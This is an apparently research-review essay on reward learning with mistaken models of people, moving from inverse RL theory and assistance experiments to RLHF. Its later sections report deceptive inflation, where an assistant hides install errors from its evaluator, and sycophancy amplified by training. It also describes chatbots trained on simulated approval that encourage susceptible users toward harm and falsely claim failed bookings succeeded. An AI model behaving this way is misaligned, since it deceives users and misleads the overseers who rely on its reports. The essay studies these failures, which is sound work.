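Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and their preferences depend on a parameter θ. People with θ near 0 prefer low numbers, and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. This person's θ is near 0, but a quirk makes them about a billion times more likely to pick a number in a tiny interval next to 1. If the interval is narrow enough, they still almost never pick from it, so a model that omits the quirk predicts their choices almost perfectly. But if the only recorded choice comes from that interval, an AI using this model wrongly concludes that θ is near 1.

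Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to occur at exactly the recorded actions. This is reassuring when nobody selected the data, but less so when an AI has an accurate planning model, because it can search for the situations where people's responses mislead Q.

Their positive result is a limit on the average error:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average KL divergence between the true and assumed models

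The average covers the situations the person actually encounters. With c = 1, lowering the divergence from 0.08 to 0.02 lowers the limit on the squared error from 0.16 to 0.04, so the error in θ is at most 0.2 instead of 0.4.

This requires that a single θ fits the data best and that both the real person and the model are strongly log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards at least as sharply as the constant c requires. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate has turned someone away from vanilla, raising it further must never turn them back. Hong and colleagues found a simple case that breaks this condition, a grid of nine squares where going up from the centre is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

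They also derive limits for particular biases. If a person discounts the future at a different rate from the one the model assumes, the divergence is at most

2 × number of actions × largest reward × difference in rates ÷ ((1 − one rate) × (1 − the other))

The limit on the divergence is proportional to the difference between the two rates, but the multiplier can be very large. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and rates of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit is 500. A model that guesses at random among the five actions has a divergence of at most 1.6, so the limit provides no useful guarantee here.

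In every test on three small grids and in the game Lunar Lander, a small error in the human model led to a small error in θ, which is more encouraging than the formula. On the grids, a simulated person could head for a distant goal of unknown value or settle for a nearer prize worth 1, with a 30% chance of slipping at each step. Some of the simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, and others were short-sighted. In Lunar Lander, the AI had to infer where the landing pad was by watching simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly.

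Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate them and treated it as the true human. As they moved the AI's model of the player step by step from a near-perfect pilot towards this network, its estimate of the landing pad's position steadily improved.

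Each test had one number to infer, and the researchers knew its true value. They needed it to measure the divergence in their theorem, which compares how the person and the model behave given the true reward function. Engineers who work from everyday logs don't know the true reward function, so they can make P very accurate without learning how large this divergence is.

Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They ask which errors in a model of human behaviour are tolerable if the AI has unlimited data. Their lenient standard requires the learned reward function to have the same best behaviour as the true one, and their strict standard requires it to rank all possible policies in the same order.

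| Assumed human model | Errors it tolerates on the lenient standard | Errors it tolerates on the strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong β |

A wrong β does no lasting harm because it only changes the scale of the rewards. The breakfast assistant's customers do not meet even the lenient condition, because a tea drinker with a cup of coffee in front of them will most likely keep it, which is not the best action.

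Neither model is robust to a wrong discount rate. Suppose a reward function includes a payment of 910 today and a return of 1,000 tomorrow. Someone who values tomorrow at 0.91 of today is indifferent to the pair, so an AI that assumes a rate of 0.91 can't tell from behaviour whether the pair belongs in the reward function. If the person's rate is really 0.90, the pair is a loss of 10, which could easily outweigh their actual preferences. With larger sums, a smaller error in the rate has the same effect.

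In their later paper, Skalse and Abate measure how bad this can get on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies alike. They prove that any error in the discount rate, or in what the AI thinks each action leads to, can produce a distance of at least 0.5, which they call very large. The Boltzmann model also fails under small changes in behaviour. When β = 1, a person who values coffee 0.004 above tea picks coffee 50.1% of the time and a person with the opposite preference picks coffee 49.9% of the time, so they behave almost identically even though they rank the drinks in opposite orders.

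Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that one reward function fits best, which is rarely true, and for measuring error by the distance between parameters. Doubling every reward moves the parameters a long way without changing any decision. A very small reward function and its negative have parameters that are close together, but they rank choices in opposite order.

Both criticisms are fair, but Skalse and Abate's theorems describe the worst case, and an algorithm need not choose a reward function with huge rewards that cancel out. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate reward functions might avoid the problem, if the candidates still include the true one. The results are compatible. Better human models give better estimates when there is little to infer and nobody is choosing the data to mislead. But an AI that searches for errors in Q may still find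 a large one.

### Asking for less than the true model

If an exact model of the human is unavailable, a less complete one may be enough. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what people think they are rating. They describe an experiment in which a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball. People watching the video thought the hand was holding the ball and rated it highly. An AI with a model of this belief could attribute the high rating to holding the ball rather than hovering near it.

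In this theory, people judge behaviour by its features. A person's rating is the sum, over all features, of each feature's perceived strength times how much the person likes it. If the AI has the perceived strengths, it can use the ratings to calculate how much the person likes each feature. In one example, a child rates four stories.

| Features the child perceives | Rating |
|---|---|
| Rule-breaking 1, moral lessons 1 | −3 |
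| Non-linear storytelling 1, moral lessons 1 | 1 |
| Scariness 1, moral lessons 1 | 0 |
| Non-linear storytelling 3, moral lessons 2 | 4 |

Subtracting twice the second row from the fourth gives non-linear storytelling a value of 2. Moral lessons must then be worth −1, which makes rule-breaking worth −2 and scariness worth 1. Four ratings are enough to predict the child's opinion of any other story with these features.

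The method fails if the person never perceives a feature that matters. Lang and Forré describe an evaluator who rates code and misses a security hole in one sample. If no other sample has a hole, the ratings are consistent with any attitude to security holes, including liking them. Adding a sample in which the evaluator notices a hole solves the problem, even though they still misjudge the original one. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no such ambiguity.

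Engineers will not know exactly which features a person has in mind, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. A belief model covers the true one if it can reproduce both the ratings and the real value of every course of behaviour, for every set of preferences the true model allows. Lang and Forré prove that a complete model that covers the true one leads to the right values. The model may use different features, as long as they translate into the person's own in a way that is consistent with the person's beliefs. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large language model, but have not tested this.

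A richer model can more easily cover the true one, but a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so it may need more varied ratings before it is complete. Engineers also can't confirm from the ratings alone that their model covers the true one. If they wrongly assume that the evaluator noticed the hole, they can fit every rating perfectly by inferring that the evaluator doesn't mind security holes.

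*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops a different assumption, that people already know how to get what they want. In its example, someone tries several genres of film before discovering that they like thrillers best. The AI sees what the person chooses but not how much they enjoy it.

What the AI can learn depends on how the person learns. Suppose the AI knows only that the person's average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks to zero. It can then find the person's favourite by assuming it is whatever they chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this rule loses at most 1 more in total than the person does. But the AI can't learn how much the person likes anything else. Someone who watches only thrillers may dislike every other genre or like them all equally.

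The AI can learn more if the person's choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern, because how often they still pick the worse option shows how strongly they prefer the better one. If they end up choosing thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%, and β = 1, then thrillers are worth about 1 unit more to them than comedies, since ln(73 ÷ 27) ≈ 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method can shrink towards zero as the choices accumulate, though it shrinks more slowly when the person rarely picks some of the options.

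This method tolerates a bad start but assumes that people end up choosing according to the Boltzmann rule. It also assumes that the AI only watches, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open what would change if the AI could act. If the breakfast assistant pours coffee every morning and people keep nine cups in ten, the method estimates that they value coffee ln 9, or about 2.2, units above tea. Recording more mornings does not change this estimate.

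## Experiments with simulated users, robots and volunteers

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied an AI that only watches while a person finds out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studied a robot that also acts for such a person. A robot with the wrong model of the person was often worse than no robot.

### Helping someone who is still learning

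In a multi-armed bandit, a player repeatedly chooses between options, or arms, that pay out at different unknown rates. In the assistive version, the person proposes an arm in each round, the robot decides which arm to pull, and the person sees the payout. The robot sees only the proposals. Regret is how much less the pair earn in total than if they had pulled the best arm every time.

If the person already knows which arm is best and proposes it more often than any other, the robot can pull whichever arm they have proposed most often. This corrects their occasional mistakes and keeps the expected regret finite however long the game lasts. Chan and colleagues prove that the same rule can fail permanently when the person is still learning.

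For example, suppose someone knows that tea satisfies them on 60% of mornings and has never tried coffee, which would satisfy them on 80%. There is a 20% chance that their first cup of coffee disappoints them. If it does, tea looks better to them, so they ask for tea. Tea soon becomes their most frequent request, and a robot that follows the rule serves it from then on. They are then satisfied on 60% of mornings instead of the 80% they would have had with coffee.

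The theorem is about people who always ask for whatever has gone best so far, and they could get stuck on tea even without a robot. The robot does more harm to someone who experiments. Someone who asks for coffee one morning in twenty would eventually discover on their own that it is better, but the robot treats each of these requests as a mistake and serves tea. A robot avoids this problem if it sometimes serves each drink regardless of the request, and does so less often over time.

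Chan and colleagues also ran simulations with four arms and 50 rounds. They trained each robot, a neural network, by trial and error alongside one kind of simulated person and then tested it with the others. The table gives the change in total payout compared with having no robot.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot trained with this kind of person | Robot trained with someone who knows the best arm |
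|---|---|---|
| Best arm so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each arm as often as it is likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal learning strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, the robot that assumed the person already knew the best arm left them worse off than having no robot. The near-optimal learner did slightly worse even with the robot that modelled it correctly, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training.

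The person who stays after a win and switches after a loss plays badly alone but is easy to help, because each proposal reveals whether the last pull won. This person's regret was 3.5 with a robot matched to them, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner, but at least twice as high with a mismatched robot.

Wrongly assuming that the person was knowledgeable also damaged the learner's inference. For three of the five strategies, its estimate of the payout rates was worse after five proposals than before it had seen anything.

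The robot had trained with a single mistaken model of the person, so P and Q were wrong in the same way. It therefore had no reason to provoke proposals that it would misread, but it did not account for the person's need to experiment. In another version of the game, the robot could either pull an arm itself or let the person play. A robot trained with learners first tried out the arms so that the person could see the results, then watched what the person chose, and then took over. A robot trained with a knowledgeable person skipped the first stage.

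Seven years later, Chan still thought it important to allow for people who are discovering what they want, but worried that the setting was too simple to be interesting. Chan would have preferred fewer theorems and an application to real human data. The paper also did not show how to build a model of human learning into a practical algorithm, because training by trial and error had avoided that problem. The counterexample still holds despite these criticisms, but they are a good reason not to treat the figures in the table as estimates of harm to real people.

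### Building houses with the wrong partner in mind

Laidlaw and colleagues tested wrong human models in a much larger game, their Minecraft building task. The assistant's neural network has four outputs. The first predicts the player's next action, and the second gives the probability of each block type at each place in the finished house. The other two suggest moves for the assistant and estimate how many points the pair will gain. Before it moves, the assistant simulates possible continuations, using the first output to predict the player's actions and the second to score the results.

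These first two outputs serve as P and Q, but both are trained on games with the same simulated player. The training program has that player's blueprint, so it can correct both outputs against the truth.

Separating prediction from action made the game much easier to learn. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard reinforcement learning method, which had to learn everything from the points. It built none of the house, and even after extensive tuning it built only 7%. AssistanceZero, which separates the two, built 27% and cut the simulated player's actions from 200 to 158.

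The researchers then trained assistants with eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight. Two models pursued points, three imitated recorded players, and three combined imitation with planning. The combined models built at about the same speed as real people. The table shows how many blocks two of the simulated players had to place or break, depending on which model the assistant had trained with.

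| Human model used to train the assistant | Actions by a human-like player (250 alone) | Actions by a near-perfect player (389 alone) |
|---|---|---|
| Near-perfect player | 230 | 401 |
| Imitation of recorded players | 204 | 529 |
| Imitation with planning | 183 | 450 |

An assistant that expected a human-like player saved that player 67 actions, while one that expected a near-perfect player saved them only 20. The near-perfect player did more work with any of these assistants than alone, especially with one that expected a human-like player. As in the bandit, P and Q were both wrong, which led to poor help.

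Sixteen volunteers then each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built once alone, once with AssistanceZero, once with a comparison assistant and once with an expert human, in random order. The comparison assistant had learned first to predict a builder's moves without seeing the blueprint and then to imitate a human helper, which resembles the early stages of chatbot training. The volunteers rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the comparison assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that AssistanceZero removed the remaining wrong blocks after they broke one or two.

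This is good evidence that an assistant trained entirely with a simulated person can help real people. It doesn't show how much the human model contributed, because the volunteers never used an AssistanceZero assistant trained with a worse human model.

### What people believe about the ground

People can know what they want but be wrong about how to get it. Shaheen, West and Zhang ran a randomised experiment with 211 volunteers, mostly students, to test whether such mistaken beliefs change the feedback people give (*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*).

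The volunteers helped to plan an elf's route across a grid full of holes, all with the same goal of reaching a cookie without falling in. The researchers showed every volunteer both grassy and icy ground, then picked one at random for that person's task. They also told each person, at random, either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. On stable ground a short route past the holes is safe, while on slippery ground a detour is worth the extra steps. Nobody saw the elf walk, so nothing in the game could correct a false belief about the ground.

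The volunteers rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route beside the holes. They then gave three kinds of feedback: choosing between two routes, dragging a route into a new shape, and placing obstacles that forced the elf to replan. The researchers measured whether the resulting routes were closer to the best ones for slippery ground or for stable ground.

On grass, people who read that the ground was slippery rated the danger 1.33 standard deviations higher than people who read that it was stable. Each standard deviation of perceived danger moved feedback 0.45 standard deviations towards the cautious routes. Multiplying the two gives the part of the effect of what people read on their feedback that came through perceived danger, which was 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.92). On ice, this part was 0.33 (0.15 to 0.55).

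The text moved feedback by a further 0.48 standard deviations on grass and 0.66 on ice that the danger rating did not explain. The total was about one standard deviation in both settings. Some volunteers may have been going along with what they thought the researchers wanted, although the text described the ground and didn't tell them which route to choose. A single rating may also have missed part of what they believed.

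Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback. This gives engineers little reason to hope that switching from comparisons to corrections would solve the problem, though it doesn't prove that the effects were equal.

Q would be the model at fault here if it assumed that people know how the ground behaves. Suppose the ground is stable, but a volunteer thinks it is slippery and picks a route four steps longer than necessary. A learner with this Q would conclude that the volunteer dislikes being near holes enough to walk four extra steps. Shaheen and colleagues measured the change in feedback, but they didn't train such a learner, so they didn't measure this misreading. They cite earlier work by Gong and Zhang, in which a learner that ignored people's false beliefs could infer the opposite of what those people wanted.

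The experiment also shows how an AI might exploit such a Q, although no AI could do so in the experiment itself. A few lines of text changed people's feedback while their goal stayed the same. If an AI scored better when people seemed to like detours, and could predict the effect of the text, it would have a reason to tell them falsely that the ground was slippery. The false belief could persist because, as Shaheen and colleagues point out, a cautious user may never let the robot try the route that would show the ground is safe.

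### Predicting a person whose goal is known

*Multi-View Decision Processes*, by Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, comes closest to varying P alone. In its simulations, a person and an AI share a reward function that both know, so the AI has no preferences to infer. Only the person is wrong about how the world works. In one simulation, the two share control of a car on a highway. The person overestimates the risk of an accident in the fast lanes and can override the AI, but incurs a penalty for doing so.

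The researchers compared an AI that knows about the person's mistake with one that assumes the person sees the world as it does. The first did considerably better, both on the highway and in a game about finding food and maintaining a shelter. When overriding carried little penalty, the AI that assumed a shared view did worse than one that adopted the person's mistaken view.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the fast, middle and slow lanes are really worth 10, 8 and 6 points, but the person thinks they are worth 3, 5.5 and 6. Overriding the AI loses the pair 1 point. An AI that expects the person to agree with it takes the fast lane. The person overrides it and moves to the slow lane, so the pair gets 5, one point less than if the AI had taken the slow lane from the start. An AI that knows what the person believes takes the middle lane. The person thinks staying there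 is worth 5.5 and switching to the slow lane would give only 5, so they leave the AI alone and the pair gets 8.

In this setting, Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that an AI that knows the person's model can do at least as well as one that assumes the person shares the AI's model. The breakfast assistant's better forecasts made the person worse off because the assistant scored its plans with a faulty Q. Here the AI scores its plans with the real reward, so a more accurate P leads to better help.

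### Training inference and action together or apart

If a mismatch between inference and action causes trouble, designers might train the two together. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) tried this in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*. Their system, BRACE, blends a person's joystick movements with those of an expert controller. One module estimates the probability of each possible goal, using a Boltzmann-rational model of the person. A second network uses these probabilities and the positions of nearby obstacles to set how much control the system takes.

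The researchers first fitted the inference module to 1,968 recorded cursor movements with known goals. They found that even well-calibrated probabilities could lead the controller to mistime its help, for instance by helping too early or holding back in a narrow passage. Joint training adjusts both the inference module and the controller based on success at the task.

| Training of the inference module | Success rate | Time to finish |
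|---|---|---|
| Fitted to recordings, then frozen | 81.5% | 4.13 s |
| Trained jointly from the start | 90.7% | 3.49 s |
| Fitted to recordings, then trained jointly | 94.9% | 3.08 s |

Twelve volunteers also used BRACE to steer a cursor past obstacles. They succeeded 98.3% of the time, compared with 72.1% without help and 86.8% when they set the level of help themselves. They didn't try the version with the frozen module, so their results don't show what joint training added. Farhadi and colleagues also present a theorem about acting on the probabilities of all the possible goals instead of only the most likely goal. They present it as showing the advantage of integrating inference and control, but a system with a frozen module could also act on all the probabilities.

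The frozen version is built much like the AI in Taylor's reconstruction. Its estimator is fixed, and its controller learns by trial and error how to act around people. Even so, training did not reward the controller for misleading the estimator, because the reward depended on the task and not on the estimate. This is close to the training that Shah recommended. Joint training would not provide the same protection if the system were scored by its own final estimate, because the inference module could then learn to report whichever goal was easiest to reach.

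AssistanceZero gained from separating prediction and action, even though BRACE gained from combining them. The results are compatible because AssistanceZero's program could check its predictions against each blueprint and keep improving them during training, whereas BRACE's frozen module could not improve.

In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski describe an assistant that offers advice, sees whether the person takes it, and works out both what they want and how they are biased. In one experiment, it helped simulated people plan a day trip, choosing from 100 sights. About half of them refused to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. An assistant that didn't know this could mistake a refusal for a lack of interest.

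De Peuter and Kaski compared this assistant with one that assumed everybody had the bias and one that assumed nobody did. Both did significantly worse after 11 interactions. As in the bandit, these assistants used the same wrong model for both learning and planning. In a second simulation, people managed a stock of three products and consistently overestimated or underestimated demand. Assistants that assumed a particular bias, or none, again did worse than one that inferred the bias.

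The second simulation also compared ways of helping.

| Type of help | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Watch the person first, then take over | 165.6 |
| Take over, but hand back control when unsure and keep learning | 163.1 |
| Give advice and keep learning | 185.5 |
| Take over, already knowing the true reward function | 187.6 |

The advantage seems to come from giving advice rather than from learning and helping at the same time. The assistant in the third row also kept learning as it acted, and it did no better than the one that learned first and then took over. De Peuter and Kaski thought the differences in what the assistants had learned in the day-trip simulation were too small to explain the results. They gave more weight to the fact that people can ignore bad advice, whereas an assistant that has taken over acts on its mistakes.

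Advice therefore limits the damage from a wrong Q, as long as people can recognise bad advice. De Peuter and Kaski warn that some biases may lead people to follow bad advice, and that an assistant with an accurate model of people could exploit their biases to weaken their control. The experiments couldn't show how likely this is, since the simulated people always fitted the assistant's general model. The assistant only had to find the right settings, such as one number for how far a person misjudged demand. Inferring wants and biases together is feasible under this narrow assumption, even though Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot separate them.

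### Poor help and profitable mistakes

In the simulations where the AI had a wrong model of the human, it helped poorly, but none of them shows an AI gaining from a difference between P and Q. Chan, Laidlaw, Farhadi and their colleagues trained their systems on real payouts, points or task results, which a system cannot raise by misreading someone. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant planned with the same human model it learned from. Dimitrakakis and colleagues gave their AI the true reward function, and Shaheen and colleagues studied only people.

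In one attempt to improve the standard method, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed or broke itself. They warned of a related danger, that such an assistant might gain by stopping the player from acting so that it could do the work instead, but they did not report seeing this. The small gridworld agents that avoided asking their parents did benefit from steering what they learned, although these agents followed a fixed rule about answers and had no model of a person.

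None of the studies covered here varies P while holding Q fixed. The breakfast assistant shows what such an experiment might find. Engineers leave its faulty Q unchanged while they bring its forecast of how many people will keep a poured cup closer to the true 90%.

| P's forecast that a poured cup will be kept | Assistant's score for pouring | Assistant's choice | Person's real average |
|---|---|---|---|
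| 40% | 1.64 | Asks | 1.73 |
| 60% | 1.82 | Pours | 1.50 |
| 90% | 2.10 | Pours | 1.50 |

As the forecast improves, the assistant's own score rises while the person's real average falls. To test this with volunteers, researchers would need to know what people wanted without inferring it from their reactions to the assistant. They could give each person a goal beforehand, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with the blueprints.

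## Language models and recommender systems trained on people's reactions

Companies that train chatbots on human feedback already run something close to the missing experiment. They fix a rule for interpreting people's reactions, then train a model to elicit reactions that score well under that rule. But they rarely know what people wanted except through those reactions, so they can't easily tell whether people end up better off.

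### Where the two models are

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model serves as Q because it treats raters' choices as noisy reports of their preferences. The chatbot takes the place of P because it learns by trial and error which answers get high scores, even if it contains no forecast of anyone's reaction.

Suppose an accurate answer is worth 1 point more to people than a flattering one, but raters pick the flattering one 60% of the time. The reward model then scores the flattering answer higher by ln(60 ÷ 40), or about 0.4 points. A better model of the raters would include a 1.4-point pull towards flattery, and with the same choices it would put the accurate answer ahead by 1 point. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies here too, so nobody can tell from the choices alone which model of the raters is right.

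Taylor's two-model AI acts partly to change what it will later believe about the person. A chatbot that trains against a finished reward model can't change how that model scores answers, which makes the match with Taylor's AI loose in this respect. The chatbot's goal is fixed and may be wrong, so it is more like the AI in the heroin example. The match is closer when a company trains on thumbs-ups from the chatbot's own users, because the chatbot acts on a person before the training counts that person's reaction.

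Many failures of such systems are ordinary proxy errors, in which the system neglects something people care about because the score leaves it out. An exploitable gap between models exists only if training has also led the system to affect people's responses in a way that the scoring rule wrongly counts as a benefit.

### Rewarding manipulation without a plan

One objection to the two-model picture is that feedback training can produce manipulative answers without any planning. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how this happens with sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief.

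The clearest case is best-of-N, a method that involves no further training of the chatbot. It draws N answers to the same question, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake in 20% of its answers, and the reward model always scores agreement above correction. The method returns a correction only if all N answers are corrections. With four answers, the chance that the user gets agreement is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. With 16, it is 97%.

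Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. In the simplest case, where every agreeing answer scores the same amount above every correction, idealised training multiplies the odds of agreement by

exp(strength of training × difference in score)

If that product is 3, the chatbot that agreed 20% of the time now agrees 83% of the time. A chatbot that never agreed with the mistake would not change, because the training would have no agreeing answers to favour.

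Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in score to the raters. They take pairs of one agreeing answer and one correction, and average the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one. If the reward model can fit the choices exactly, it scores agreement higher on average when this figure is positive. The figure can be negative even when most raters prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth pair the correction is so good that they choose the correction 95% of the time. The average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 = −0.11, so the reward model scores correction higher on average.

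The researchers tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess or a challenge to a correct answer. For each resulting prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N returned more sycophantic answers on those prompts and fewer on the rest, so the same procedure can make a chatbot more or less honest depending on which answers the reward model scores higher.

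This is good evidence of a proxy error that gets worse with optimisation, though it doesn't show that a chatbot foresees people's reactions. The objection is therefore right about the mechanism, but the incentive remains, because trying many answers and keeping the ones that score well takes the place of forecasting those reactions.

Knowing whether the model plans still helps predict what it will do next. A habit selected by training should appear mainly in situations like those in training, while a model that forecasts reactions could find new ways to manipulate people. Researchers could test for the difference by telling a model something new about a user, such as that this user approves only of blunt criticism, and seeing whether it adapts without being trained on such users. They could also test whether it gives up approval now to get more later. The most direct evidence of planning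 would be to find an internal forecast of the user's reaction and show that altering the forecast changes the model's answer.

Ordinary conversations reveal much less. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses models that give up an answer when a user asks them to reconsider. A model may do this sensibly, since people are more likely to question a wrong answer, or it may give way out of a habit that raters have rewarded. The paper favours the second explanation, but the study had no access to the models' internals, and the paper acknowledges that correcting an error and giving way look the same from the outside.

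### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People often judge an AI's work without seeing all of it. For example, a user of a chatbot that browses the web rates the answer without seeing the pages behind it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what feedback training does in this situation. In its theory, the evaluator sees some evidence, forms a belief about what probably happened, and makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on that belief. Q, the model used in training, correctly treats the choices as Boltzmann-rational, but wrongly assumes that the evaluator saw everything and is therefore comparing what actually happened.

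In one of their examples, an assistant installs software while the evaluator reads the log. The assistant can add an instruction that hides error messages. In a version with invented numbers, the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 4 points, a failure with a visible error −2, a failure with a hidden error −3, and not trying 0. An empty log could mean that the assistant didn't try or that it hid a failure, and the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that it hid one.

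| What the assistant does | True average value | How good it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Installs normally | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installs and hides any errors | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Doesn't try | 0.0 | −0.6 |

Training on this evaluator's choices favours hiding errors, and would stop doing so only if the evaluator thought that at least two-thirds of empty logs meant a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues trained a small simulated assistant on an example of this kind, and it switched from hiding errors to normal logging exactly where their theory predicted.

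Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. The assistant looks better than the best policy because it makes the evaluator overestimate its work more than that policy would. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the assistant does a worse job in order to stop the evaluator underestimating it. Suppose a quiet, successful installation is worth 4 points but leaves an empty log, and one with a long log is worth 3 because the evaluator has to read it. If the evaluator thinks an empty log means success only 60% of the time, the quiet installation looks worth 2.4, so the training favours the long log. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole hour-long meeting proving how much work they did last week, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

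They prove that at least one of these failures occurs whenever the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look equally good. The proof assumes unlimited feedback and a log that depends only on what happened. It rests on a simple identity:

how good a policy looks = its true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If a policy looks better than the best one but is really worse, the difference has to come from the last two terms. Either the overestimate has grown, which is deceptive inflation, or the underestimate has shrunk, which is overjustification.

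This is a clear theoretical case of a gap between models. The assistant's actions change what the evaluator believes, training favors actions that increase approval this way, and the reward model counts that approval as value. The gap would close if the evaluator knew exactly which policy the assistant was following and reasoned perfectly about it, because hiding errors would then no longer deceive the evaluator. Lang and colleagues consider such an evaluator unrealistic.

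Giving the training a correct account of the evaluator's beliefs helps, but not always. In four small tests with a simulated evaluator, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the evaluator's partial view found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

Some outcomes look identical to the evaluator. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, the system can learn only their average value from the evaluator's choices. An average of 4 points could mean that each is worth 4, or that the normal installation is worth −92 and the one with error hiding turned on is worth 100. A system that learned the second pair of values would hide errors even though its model of the evaluator was correct.

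### Training on the approval of simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots directly on the approval of users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot held conversations and the simulated users rated its messages from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained it to imitate the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid responses like those in the bottom sixteenth, and repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

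| Situation | Average rating before training | Average rating after | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat is tempted to do something harmful | 4.30 | 8.61 | Encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails out of their sight | 2.91 | 8.28 | Claim that the booking succeeded, or put the user off booking |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | 8.35 | 9.50 | Leave out the dangers |
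| A user asks a political question | 6.76 | 9.62 | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one of the therapy conversations, a chef who had survived an overdose asked about taking heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained chatbot called it a great idea.

In the therapy situation in the first row, every user approves of encouragement to do harm. Williams and colleagues thought that unrealistic, so they also tried a population in which only 2% did and the rest preferred replies that helped them change. The chatbot could see notes about each user, which described the susceptible ones as gullible or dependent on its advice. It learned to encourage those users to do harm and to behave well with everyone else. Its average rating rose from 4.30 to 6.50 among susceptible users and from 6.79 to 7.14 among the others. A chatbot trained only with susceptible users got an average of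 1.42 from the others.

The chatbot could also identify susceptible users from notes that didn't describe gullibility. In a follow-up where half of the users were susceptible, the only difference in the notes was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to use colour as its cue faster than it had learned to use gullibility. In another version, the two kinds of user started with identical messages, and the chatbot had to tell them apart from their replies. It was less accurate in that version, where about 75% of its conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with the others.

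This is the best evidence so far of a gap between a language model's models of people. A person's favourite colour has no bearing on whether stealing or taking drugs would be good for them. It only predicted how they would react, and the scoring rule used that reaction to measure how good the advice was.

Some of these situations match the drug example more closely than others. Users in the therapy chats already wanted encouragement, so the chatbot didn't have to change what they wanted to win their approval. The users who were unsure are a closer match. The chatbot's advice made them more likely to do the harmful thing, they then reported enjoying it, and their later ratings went up. The system therefore brought about an action and was credited for the pleasure that followed, as in the drug example. But the researchers had set up the simulation so that harmful actions led to good experiences,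 which they acknowledge is somewhat unrealistic.

The results also don't show planning. The chatbot's behaviour arose through random variation, in conversations where it spoke only once or twice. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. However, the chatbot trained only on users who were unsure what to do also lied about bookings, where its average rating was 7.68 instead of 2.91. This suggests something broader than a habit tied to one situation, which could be a general forecast of what users like to hear or just a general tendency to please.

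The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. With a susceptible user struggling with addiction, it planned to avoid mentioning the drug's negative consequences, while claiming that this was for the user's own good. In rare cases it wrote openly about exploiting the user. A model's written reasoning may not be what produces its answer, and the prompt had also repeatedly pressed the chatbot to explain its motives. Williams and colleagues conclude that the reasoning can't establish whether the chatbot acted with intent, and suggest that the training had taught it to justify whatever had earned approval.

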